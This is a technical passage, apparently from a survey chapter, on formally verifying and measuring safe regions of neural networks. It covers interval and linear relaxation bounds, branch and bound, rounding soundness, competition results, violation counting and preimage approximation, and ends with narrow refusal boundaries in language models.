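Properties 7 and 8 need different treatment. Repairing a network for property 8 can also bring it closer to its lookup table, because the table already satisfies the property. The extended property 7 conflicts with two of the tables, so any successful repair of the networks trained on them must make their outputs differ from those tables. A repair loop that also requires a perfect fit to the tables therefore cannot finish.

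### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what happens when the data contradicts the specification.

| Method | Guarantee | Side effects outside the region | Behaviour under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of unsafe labels | The safe set stays inside the demonstrated area if the samples are dense enough and the slope is limited | The system may treat safe states as unsafe and fail to reach its goal | Relabelling safe states creates conflicts and can shrink or distort the safe set |
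| Safety-domain training | The region holds if a proved upper bound on the loss is low enough | Errors can increase near the domains | The outcome depends on $\lambda/k$ and $c/n$ |
| Final layer | The output stays within the limits for any weights, if the limits and the model of the system are correct | The system can stall or come to depend on the layer | The specification always takes priority |
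| Training on proved bounds | The specification holds once the loss is zero | Accuracy can fall, especially when classes are close together | Adding a data term brings back the same trade-off as in safety-domain training |
| Counterexample loop | The region holds if the loop ends with a proof | Any output can change | The loop may never end if the network also has to fit the conflicting labels |
| Local repair | The region holds if the correction is larger than a proved bound on the violation | Changes stay within a border of chosen width | The specification takes priority inside the region |

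When a few measured quantities define a narrow region, a final layer or a local correction is usually better than training, because neither depends on how many contrary examples the training set contains. For a region of images, both would first need a reliable way to recognise the region. The developer then has to rely on training, and should resolve any conflicting labels before choosing $\lambda$.

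## Proving that a stated region holds

A verifier takes a trained network, a specification and a time limit, and reports that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. For a violation, it also returns a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "holds" result usually has no evidence that is as easy to check, so its reliability depends on the verifier being correct.

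A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and an attack that answers "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, because a sound but incomplete verifier can at worst fail to confirm a good network.

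### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. It is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. A 3-SAT puzzle lists clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to set each variable to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that every clause is true.

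A small network can encode such a puzzle. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of one such unit per clause, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true. This assumes the inputs are 0 or 1, so a second output sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ over all variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 can therefore solve the puzzle.

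NP-completeness describes the worst case. The 2026 verification competition included 100 puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all.

### Interval bounds on a small band

The network

$$f(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is the two-unit network for the band, with the width set to 1. Its score is positive exactly when $|x| < 0.5$. Suppose the specification requires a positive score on $[-0.4, 0.4]$. The lowest score there is 0.1, at either end, so the property is true.

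*Interval arithmetic*, also called interval bound propagation, tries to prove this by tracking the range of each number through the network:

1. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −0.4 and 0.4.
2. Both ReLU outputs therefore lie between 0 and 0.4.
3. The score is therefore at least $0.5 - 0.4 - 0.4 = -0.3$.

The bound is correct, but it is below zero, so it does not prove that the region holds. Step 3 allows both units to reach 0.4 at once, although for any input one of them is zero. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores how the units depend on each other.

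Splitting the interval at 0 is enough to prove the property. On $[0, 0.4]$ the second unit is always zero, so the score is at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. By symmetry, the same bound holds on $[-0.4, 0]$. Without a split, the bound on $[-r, r]$ is $0.5 - 2r$, which is positive only for $r < 0.25$, so interval arithmetic alone can prove only half of the true region.

A property can be even harder to prove with interval arithmetic when the network separates "stop" from "go" more sharply. Suppose the four-unit network with the flat-topped score represents the band of width 0.02, and its score changes from $+m$ to $-m$ over a distance of 0.005 at each edge. Interval arithmetic can then prove the property only for $|x_1| < 0.00125$, an eighth of the band, compared with half the band for the two-unit network. The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its answer as well as on what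 the answer is. In one set of competition problems, networks are rewritten as equivalent ones in which more units can be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Changing the weights cannot remove the limit completely. Suppose three neighbouring intervals on a line need the answers "go", "stop" and "go", as they do across a band. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for any ReLU network, one of the three contains a smaller interval for which interval arithmetic cannot prove the right answer. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If nine evenly spaced points have alternating labels, no such network allows interval arithmetic to prove the right answer even halfway from every point to the edge of its region. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify all of these regions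 correctly, so the limit comes from the proof method. Both results concern interval arithmetic without splitting.

### Linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* keeps some of the relationship between units by bounding each one with straight lines instead of two numbers. Let $h$ be the input to a ReLU unit, and suppose it ranges from $l$ to $u$. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is always on, and if $u \le 0$ it is always off, so no approximation is necessary. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, give the usual bounds for this case:

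$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve.

On $[-0.4, 0.4]$ the upper lines for the two units in the example are $0.5x + 0.2$ and $-0.5x + 0.2$. The $x$ terms cancel in their sum, which is 0.4, so the score is at least 0.1. Linear relaxation therefore finds the exact minimum without splitting the interval, and the limit of 0.25 applies only to interval arithmetic. Linear relaxation also gives the exact minimum for the four-unit network on any interval that lies inside the band and has the same centre.

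The choice of $\alpha$ affects the upper limit on the example's score, which requires a lower line for each unit. Slopes of 0 and 1 give a limit of 0.9, while equal slopes give the true maximum of 0.5. Leading tools adjust these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

Relaxation is exact here partly because the score is lowest at the ends of the interval, where the upper lines touch the ReLU curves. In the middle, each line is 0.2 above its curve. In a deeper network, such errors pass into later layers, which add their own, and the final bound can be far too low.

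### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* combines cheap bounds with splitting. To prove that a score is positive throughout a region, it works as follows:

1. Put the whole region on a list.
2. Take a piece from the list and search it for a counterexample. If the search finds one, stop and report a violation.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the score over the piece. If the bound is positive, the piece is finished.
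4. Otherwise, split the piece in two and put both parts on the list.
5. Return to step 2. If the list is empty, report that the property holds. If time runs out first, report "unknown".

A split can divide the range of one input, or it can separate the cases where one unstable unit is on from those where it is off. In the example, splitting at $x = 0$ does both. Input splits suit networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting on units is usually more practical. Splitting on units is also guaranteed to finish, because every piece becomes linear once all its units are fixed. Input splits with interval bounds may never finish if the lowest score in the region is exactly zero.

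### Reluplex and other solvers

Exact verification of this kind began with solver-based methods, particularly Reluplex. Cohen and Stricman describe Reluplex as an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It searches for a counterexample by assigning values to the units and repeatedly correcting those that violate a constraint. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when that unit needs repeated correction, which avoids most of the $2^{300}$ combinations in practice, though in the worst case it still has to try them all. Reluplex's developers later produced a faster successor called Marabou.

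Other methods translate the network into a mixed-integer program and pass it to a general solver. The program is an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable unit. Szász and colleagues warn that shortcuts inside such solvers can make the verification unsound.

The original proofs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem on the same networks. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

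### What narrowness changes

A proof requires the lowest score in the region to exceed the error in the calculated bound. Near the edge of a region, the score approaches zero, which leaves no room for that error.

In the four-unit network, for example, suppose interval arithmetic has proved that the output is "stop" up to a point on the slope at the band's edge, a distance $D$ from where the score changes sign. The next piece runs from $D$ to a smaller distance $d$. The bound is positive only if this piece is narrower than $d$, so each piece covers less than half of the remaining distance. Starting at the top of the slope, 0.0025 from the crossing, it takes eight pieces to get within 0.00001 of the crossing, and no finite number of pieces reaches it.

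Eight pieces are enough here because the edge is straight and parallel to an axis. If an edge curves or runs diagonally, the pieces have to be small along the edge as well as across it, so the number needed grows rapidly with the number of inputs, as it does for the cells in training on proved bounds. Linear relaxation can follow a slanted edge and often needs far fewer pieces, but errors from deeper layers still limit how close to the edge it can get.

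The specification should leave a thin strip at each edge where either answer is acceptable. If the specification requires "stop" up to exactly 0.01 and "go" immediately beyond that, the network's boundary must be exactly at 0.01, and a tiny error in one weight makes the property false. Training for a margin inside the region also creates slack, but requires a steeper slope.

### Rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones. Suppose a network computes the band's score, $0.01 - |x_1|$, by adding 16,777,216 and later subtracting it. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are at least 1 apart, so the score rounds to zero, which means "stop", for every $|x_1|$ up to about 0.51. The band becomes about 1.02 wide instead of 0.02, even though a proof about the real-number network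 would be correct.

Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical* soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from *practical* soundness, which concerns the outputs the deployed network computes. These networks can give different outputs because the deployed one rounds, and the rounded result depends on the order of additions, which can vary between runs on parallel hardware. They prove that theoretically sound methods, including interval arithmetic, are not necessarily practically sound. They also designed networks that behaved differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Calculating the bounds exactly would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

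Those networks were built to deceive, so they provide little evidence of how often rounding matters in ordinary ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) provides some. It reports counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, so the contest was scored twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a millionth. Excluding SobolBox, a tool that does not guarantee its proofs, 7 answers were judged wrong under exact scoring and 58 with the tolerance. This is a small share of the thousands of answers, but a narrow region has more of its inputs near an edge, where such disputes arise.

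One remedy is to calculate bounds for the rounded network directly. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines a form of interval arithmetic whose results contain every output the rounded network can produce. According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds are safe for a deployed sum if they follow the order of additions that gives the most extreme result, but that order can be hard to find. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. A developer who knows such a limit for the whole network can, as a simple precaution, require a score above that limit instead of above zero.

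### How far verifiers reach

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, led in 2025. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them (94%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92%), PyRAT 2,679 (79%) and NeuralSAT 2,637 (78%). The problems changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress. Vibecheck was new, and its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

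The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
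| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every problem on the largest network, VGG-16, but left more than a third unsettled on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps most units stable. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

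Verification can take too long even for networks trained to make it easy. Before the contest, the designer of one problem set ran α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for one network.

Errors also vary between tools. In the 2026 main track, Vibecheck and PyRAT gave no answers judged wrong, α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample. They can omit false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, and warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools.

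Another set tests soundness directly, using networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. These counterexamples resemble a narrow region that the network gets wrong. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck in 39. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then calculates bounds without splitting, found none. It had done almost as well as the leaders on some easier sets, so success on ordinary problems is weak evidence that a tool can find small failures.

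### Certifying a learned barrier function

Training does not guarantee that a learned barrier function marks a set of states that the system will never leave. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, show how to certify one. In their notation, a score $B(x)$ of zero or less marks the set, the opposite sign from the barrier functions in the previous section. If the system moves from state $x$ to state $f(x)$ in one step, the condition to prove is

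$$B(f(x)) \le \gamma B(x) \quad\text{whenever } B(x)\le 0,$$

for some $\gamma \ge 0$. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so the next state is also in the set, and so is every state after it.

Suppose the state is a single number, each step multiplies it by 0.9, and the set is $|x| \le 0.01$. With $B(x) = |x| - 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the left side is always 0.001 below the right, so the condition holds. A disturbance of up to 0.001 per step cannot push the system out of the set, but a larger one can. Halving the width of the set halves this limit, so a certificate for a narrower set needs a more accurate model of the system.

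A learned score can also be zero or less in places that are not safe. Suppose $B$ is negative on a second, unsafe band between 0.05 and 0.07. A system that moves in steps could jump from the safe band to the unsafe one without landing on a state where $B$ is positive, and the condition would still hold at every step.

Vaisi and colleagues deal with this in two stages. They first use a verifier to find safe states where the condition provably holds. Within those states, they look for one connected piece of the set and check that $B$ is positive on all the other states the system could reach from it in one step. The method is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to find a valid set even when one exists. It also requires the barrier network to have only one hidden layer and the system model to be a ReLU network itself.

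General verifiers can check similar properties once someone has combined the controller, the system model and the certificate into one network. The 2026 competition had 12 such problems, with two to six state variables. Three tools settled them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. For the drone problems in the table above, the tools must check whether a learned score proves that the controller is stable on ring-shaped sets of states. Although the network has only 275 parameters, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved any of them.

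### What a proof leaves open

A proof cannot show that its specification covers the right inputs, and the mismatch can be large even when the specification comes from a realistic problem.

One set of properties in the competition concerns a camera that moves through a room while a network identifies objects. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. But the allowed movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, so the proofs don't cover a robot that moves by a centimetre.

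One of the sentence classifiers is meant to recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers rephrased each question in several ways, converted the versions into numbers and drew the smallest box that contains them. A proof covers the whole box, including points that may match no sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be at such points. A new way of asking the question can also fall outside the box.

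A specification can match the intended inputs more closely if a second network generates the images given to the classifier. In another competition set, a generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit image, and the verifier checks the classifier's answer over a range of slants. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and found counterexamples to the other eight. These proofs cover changes that would be hard to describe pixel by pixel, but they apply only to slanted digits that the generator can produce, and someone still has to compare those with real handwriting.

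## Measuring how much of a region is safe

Unlike a proof, which covers the whole region, a counterexample shows only that the property fails somewhere in it. A verifier reports a violation whether a network fails on a tiny part of the region or on most of it. A developer choosing between two such networks, or deciding where to collect more training data, needs to know how much of the region is unsafe and where the unsafe parts are.

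### Counting violations

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the *violation rate* as the share of the covered inputs on which a network breaks its specification. The paper treats inputs as rounded to a fixed number of decimals, so there are finitely many of them. *#DNN-Verification* is the task of counting the violations among these inputs.

Any sound and complete verifier can produce an exact count:

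1. Search the region for a violation. If there is none, its violation rate is 0%.
2. Search the region for an input that meets the specification. If there is none, its violation rate is 100%.
3. Otherwise, split the region in half and repeat both searches on each part.

In a two-input example with inputs rounded to two decimals, this procedure finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%.

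Counting violations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The proof reuses the 3-SAT encoding behind NP-completeness, which gives exactly one violation for each solution of the 3-SAT formula, so counting violations also counts solutions. The exact counter is slow even on small networks. It needed more than three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 ReLU units, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

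Marzari and colleagues therefore built an approximate counter, CountingProVe, which follows one random path through the splits instead of all of them:

1. Find some violations by random sampling, and split the region so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
3. After $s$ splits, count the violations in the remaining piece exactly. Multiply the count by $2^s$ to make up for the discarded pieces, then by $2^{-\beta}$ as a safety margin.
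4. Repeat the whole process $t$ times and keep the smallest estimate as a lower limit.

Each violation survives all the random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, so without the margin the estimate is right on average, even if the splits are uneven. With the margin, the estimate averages $2^{-\beta}$ times the true count, so by Markov's inequality one run overestimates with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The lower limit is wrong only if all $t$ runs overestimate, which has probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. For $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, this bound is about 0.8%.

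Counting the inputs that meet the specification gives an upper limit on violations in the same way. Marzari and colleagues report the resulting ranges with at least 99% confidence. Each limit alone reaches 99.2% confidence, but only 98.4% is guaranteed for both together.

They applied the counter to property 2 of ACAS Xu, which fails on 34 of the 45 networks (Katz and colleagues had reported 35). On network 2.7, the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%, so the counterexample a verifier returns is one of a great many. The calculation took four hours.

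The range is much less informative for a network with few violations or none. α,β-CROWN proved that network 3.3 satisfies property 2 everywhere, but CountingProVe could only place the network's violation rate between 0% and 2.54%. Even with perfectly balanced splits, the margin of $2^{-0.02}$ limits the proved safe share to 98.6%, so the upper bound on violations cannot fall below 1.4%.

Plain random sampling does better than CountingProVe on these networks. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, introduces a second method and checks it against a million random points per network. On network 2.7, the sampling took half a second and gave a violation rate of 2.65%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true rate is between 2.49% and 2.81% with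 99% confidence. CountingProVe is not clearly better for rarer violations either. If sampling finds none, nothing guides the splits, and a single run that ends in a piece without violations reduces the lower limit to zero.

### Listing safe boxes

A violation rate does not show where the violations are. The second method, ε-ProVe, produces a list of boxes in which the network is almost entirely safe. Listing the safe set exactly is at least as hard as counting it, so ε-ProVe relies on samples:

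1. Draw $n$ random points from the box and run the network on each.
2. If every point is safe, add the box to the safe list. If every point is unsafe, add it to the unsafe list.
3. If the results are mixed, split the box in two and test both parts.
4. Stop splitting when a box reaches a minimum side length $\varepsilon$, and leave any box that is still mixed off both lists.

The number of samples depends on how much of each listed box has to be safe. Call this share $R$. If less than $R$ of a box is safe, the chance that all $n$ samples are safe is below $R^n$. For $m$ boxes to be right together with probability at least $\alpha$, it is enough that $(1-R^n)^m \ge \alpha$, which gives

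$$n \ge \log_R\!\big(1-\alpha^{1/m}\big).$$

With $R = 0.99$, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $m = 1{,}000$, each step requires 983 samples. With probability 95%, at most 1% of each listed box is then unsafe.

The theorem requires $m$ to be at least the number of boxes on the longer list. Counting every box tested would be safer, because each test is another chance to accept a bad box. Even raising $m$ to a million increases $n$ only to 1,671.

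Marzari and colleagues used stricter values, with $R = 0.995$, $\alpha = 0.999$ and 3,500 samples. On ACAS Xu network 2.7, ε-ProVe listed 2,165 safe boxes in 23.6 seconds. The boxes covered 95.69% of the property's input box, while random sampling found 97.35% of it to be safe. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, the boxes covered 64.7% of the input box in about a minute, while sampling found 67.6% to be safe. The researchers also counted the violations exactly in all 252 boxes listed for a small two-input network. Only two contained any, and the worse one was 0.05% unsafe, a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

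ε-ProVe can still miss a thin region in two ways. Suppose a developer wants a list of the places where a network outputs "stop", the network classifies the band of width 0.02 perfectly, and the smallest box has sides of 0.05. No box fits inside the band, and every box that touches it is at least 60% "go". The samples are therefore mixed at every step and ε-ProVe lists none of the band, which is at least a cautious error.

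Suppose the band where the network does not output "go" is only 0.002 wide, or 0.1% of the square, and the developer wants a list of the places where it does. There is a 37% chance that the first 983 samples all miss the band. If they do, ε-ProVe lists the whole square as "go" and stops. This result still meets the guarantee, because less than 1% of the listed box is wrong.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage. If inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the safe set divides into boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$, then in $d$ dimensions ε-ProVe finds at least $\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$ of the safe set, provided that $R > 1-\varepsilon^d$. For a thin region, $k$ is small and the guaranteed share shrinks quickly. In five dimensions with $R = 0.995$, the condition on $R$ requires $\varepsilon$ to be above 0.34. A box three times that wide does not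 fit in the input space, so $k$ is at most 2 and the guaranteed coverage is zero. The high coverage on ACAS Xu is therefore an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that generates candidate regions with an ensemble of randomised decision trees and refines them with further samples. The method's guarantees on purity and coverage are also statistical.

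Such lists can still be useful in training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses an approximate list of violating inputs to guide the training of a safety certificate, then passes the trained certificate to a formal verifier. If the list misses a region, violations may remain there, but the omission cannot lead to a false proof.

### Approximating the preimage from inside and outside

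The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. The preimage of the output "stop" is the network's actual "stop" region, which a developer can compare with the specified one. Zhang and colleagues' tool, PREMAP, computes two approximations of this region, an inner one that lies entirely within it and an outer one that contains all of it.

Both come from linear relaxation. Suppose $g(x) \ge 0$ means "stop", and relaxation has produced two linear functions with

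$$\underline g(x) \le g(x) \le \overline g(x)$$

throughout a box. Every point in the box with $\underline g(x) \ge 0$ is certainly in the preimage, and every point with $\overline g(x) < 0$ is certainly outside it. The conditions $\underline g(x) \ge 0$ and $\overline g(x) \ge 0$ therefore cut an inner and an outer polytope out of the box. If the output has to meet several conditions, each one contributes another flat side.

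The network $g(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows why splitting matters. Its preimage is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Over the range from −1 to 1, the best lower function is the constant −0.5, so the inner approximation is empty. One upper function, $0.5 - x$, gives an outer approximation from −1 to 0.5. After a split at 0, the network is linear on each half, and both approximations are exact.

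PREMAP always splits the piece where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume. It estimates this difference by sampling. The samples only guide the search, so a bad estimate cannot put a point from outside the preimage into the inner approximation. As in ordinary branch and bound, PREMAP splits on inputs when there are few of them and on ReLU units for images.

Choosing which input to divide is difficult at first because the inner approximation may stay empty whichever input is divided. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each choice by how close the sampled points come to satisfying the linear conditions. Compared with a score based on volume alone, this reduced the number of inner polytopes by 44% and the run time by 51% on average across three control tasks.

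The table shows results for inner approximations. Coverage is the share of the preimage's volume that the polytopes include. Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling.

| Task | Inputs that could vary | Hidden units | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft formation control, widest input range | Several state variables | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
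| Digit image, every pixel changes by up to 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digit image, any change to an 8 × 7 corner patch | 56 | 600 | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

An exact method took about 53 minutes on the parking task. The last row shows that the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty, since unrestricted changes to 56 pixels were much harder than small changes to all 784.

PREMAP can also give useful information when a verifier runs out of time. With pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not determine whether a digit classifier was robust around one image. In three seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the input region. That estimate comes from sampling, so a sliver could remain uncovered.

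Polytopes suit thin diagonal regions better than boxes do, because their sides can slant. The volume target suits these regions less well, because it applies to the total volume. Suppose a network outputs "stop" on the band of width 0.02, which has an area of 0.04, and on a separate patch with an area of 1. An inner approximation can reach 90% coverage without including any of the band. An outer approximation always includes the band, but under a target of at most 110% of the true volume, it could make the band more than three times its real width. A developer can avoid both problems by running PREMAP on a small box around the band.

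### Certain bounds on a probability

The branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues replaces ε-ProVe's samples with proved bounds. It starts from the fact that the probability of a safe output is between 0 and 1, and narrows that range step by step:

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability and calculate bounds on the network's score in each.
2. If a box is provably safe, add its probability to the lower limit.
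3. If a box is provably unsafe, subtract its probability from the upper limit.
4. Split the remaining boxes and return to step 1.

The true probability is always between the two limits, so a developer can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge if a score of exactly zero has probability zero and the method eventually splits every box in every direction. They do not account for rounding errors when adding the probabilities.

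Suppose the band is 0.02 wide, inputs are spread evenly over the square, and repeated halving has produced strips 1/128 wide. The two strips next to the centre line are provably "stop" and make up 0.78% of the square. The next strip on each side contains an edge of the band, so those two are undecided. The probability of "stop" is therefore between 0.78% and 1.56%, and further splits narrow this range towards the true 1%. The lower limit was zero until the strips were this thin.

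The same thing happened with rare violations on ACAS Xu. The table shows the proved range for the violation rate of property 2 alongside exact rates from a separate counter.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for the exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |
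| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |

After an hour, network 4.9 had the narrowest range in percentage points but the widest relative to its rate, with an upper limit more than three times the lower one. In 13 of 36 comparisons, the method found a tighter upper limit than ε-ProVe in less time, even though ε-ProVe's limit holds only with 99.9% confidence.

The number of inputs is the main obstacle. On census data, Boetius and colleagues could check a fairness requirement with up to seven variables in under 30 minutes, but eight variables took more than an hour. Making the network larger had little effect in tests with four variables. They suggest splitting on ReLU units, though the resulting pieces are no longer boxes and calculating their probabilities takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses that approach. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural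 Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses boxes, chooses them with a regression tree and stops when the range is narrower than a set limit.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Result | Guarantee | Most inputs tested | Thin regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An estimated rate | Holds with a chosen probability | 22 | Misses regions that no sample hits |
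| CountingProVe | A range for the rate | Holds with a chosen probability | 10 | The lower limit tends to fall to zero |
| ε-ProVe | A list of boxes | Each box is almost entirely safe, with a chosen probability | 22 | Can omit a thin safe region or overlook a thin unsafe one |
| PREMAP | Inner and outer polytopes | Certain, except for the coverage figure | 784 | The inner approximation can omit them, but the outer one cannot |
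| Branch and bound | A range for the probability | Certain, apart from rounding | 8, with 7 finished in an hour | Remain undecided until the boxes are small enough |

Sampling is the best first step when the specification already defines the region, because every sample can then come from inside it. A developer who needs certainty can use branch and bound when there are only a handful of inputs, and PREMAP when there are more. ε-ProVe is better for finding large failures quickly than for ruling out small ones.

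### What the percentage refers to

Every figure here depends on an assumption about how likely each input is. #DNN-Verification treats all covered inputs as equally likely, and Marzari and colleagues suggest using the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. That estimate works only if the system encounters all those inputs equally often.

A network's measured failure rate depends on which inputs are counted. The classifier that outputs "go" everywhere has a failure rate of 1% if inputs are spread evenly over the square, but 68% if $x_1$ follows a normal distribution centred on the band with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the specification covers only the band, the violation rate is 100%. A developer who uses a rate conditional on the input being in the region also needs to estimate how often such inputs occur.

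Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the coordinates used to describe them. ACAS Xu records an intruder's position as a distance and an angle. If all distances up to some maximum are equally likely, half of the sampled intruders are in the nearer half of the range, which contains only a quarter of the area on a map. The 2.65% rate for network 2.7 is a share of a box in these coordinates, so it doesn't measure how common such cases are in real encounters.

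Volume is even harder to interpret for images. If each of 784 pixels can vary within a fixed range, narrowing every range by 1% removes 99.96% of the volume. Almost all of the volume is therefore near the outer limits of the allowed changes, so high coverage is little evidence that images closer to the original are safe.

Branch and bound can use more realistic distributions if it can calculate the probability of a box. These include distributions with independent variables, mixtures, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. A developer still has to choose the distribution, and may have too little data on a rare region to choose well. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method for calculating guaranteed limits when the distribution and the dependence between inputs are known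 only approximately, but it has not yet been implemented or tested on standard problems.

If an adversary chooses the inputs, a violation rate of one in a billion offers no protection, whatever distribution it was measured under, because the adversary needs to find only one violation.

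## Narrow regions in language models

A language model has a narrow safe region when it must refuse a small set of requests but answer very similar ones. The methods for defining and checking a region in a control system rely on measured quantities as inputs, such as distances and speeds. Text has no such quantities, so even the width of a region is hard to define.

### What changes when the input is text

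Suppose a city council runs an assistant that may describe local politics but must not campaign. It should answer "Write a summary of the mayor's speech at the debate" and decline "Write a defence of the mayor's speech at the debate". Both requests are harmless, and another service could reasonably answer them. López-Ávila and colleagues describe this kind of boundary as a choice by whoever deploys the model rather than an objective fact.

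The two requests differ in one word out of ten. "What did the mayor say when the candidates debated?" means nearly the same as the first request but shares only the word "the" with it. If distance is the number of changed words, the request for a summary is closer to the request for advocacy than to an ordinary rewording of itself. The robustness radius around the first request must then be zero, because a radius of one word already includes the second.

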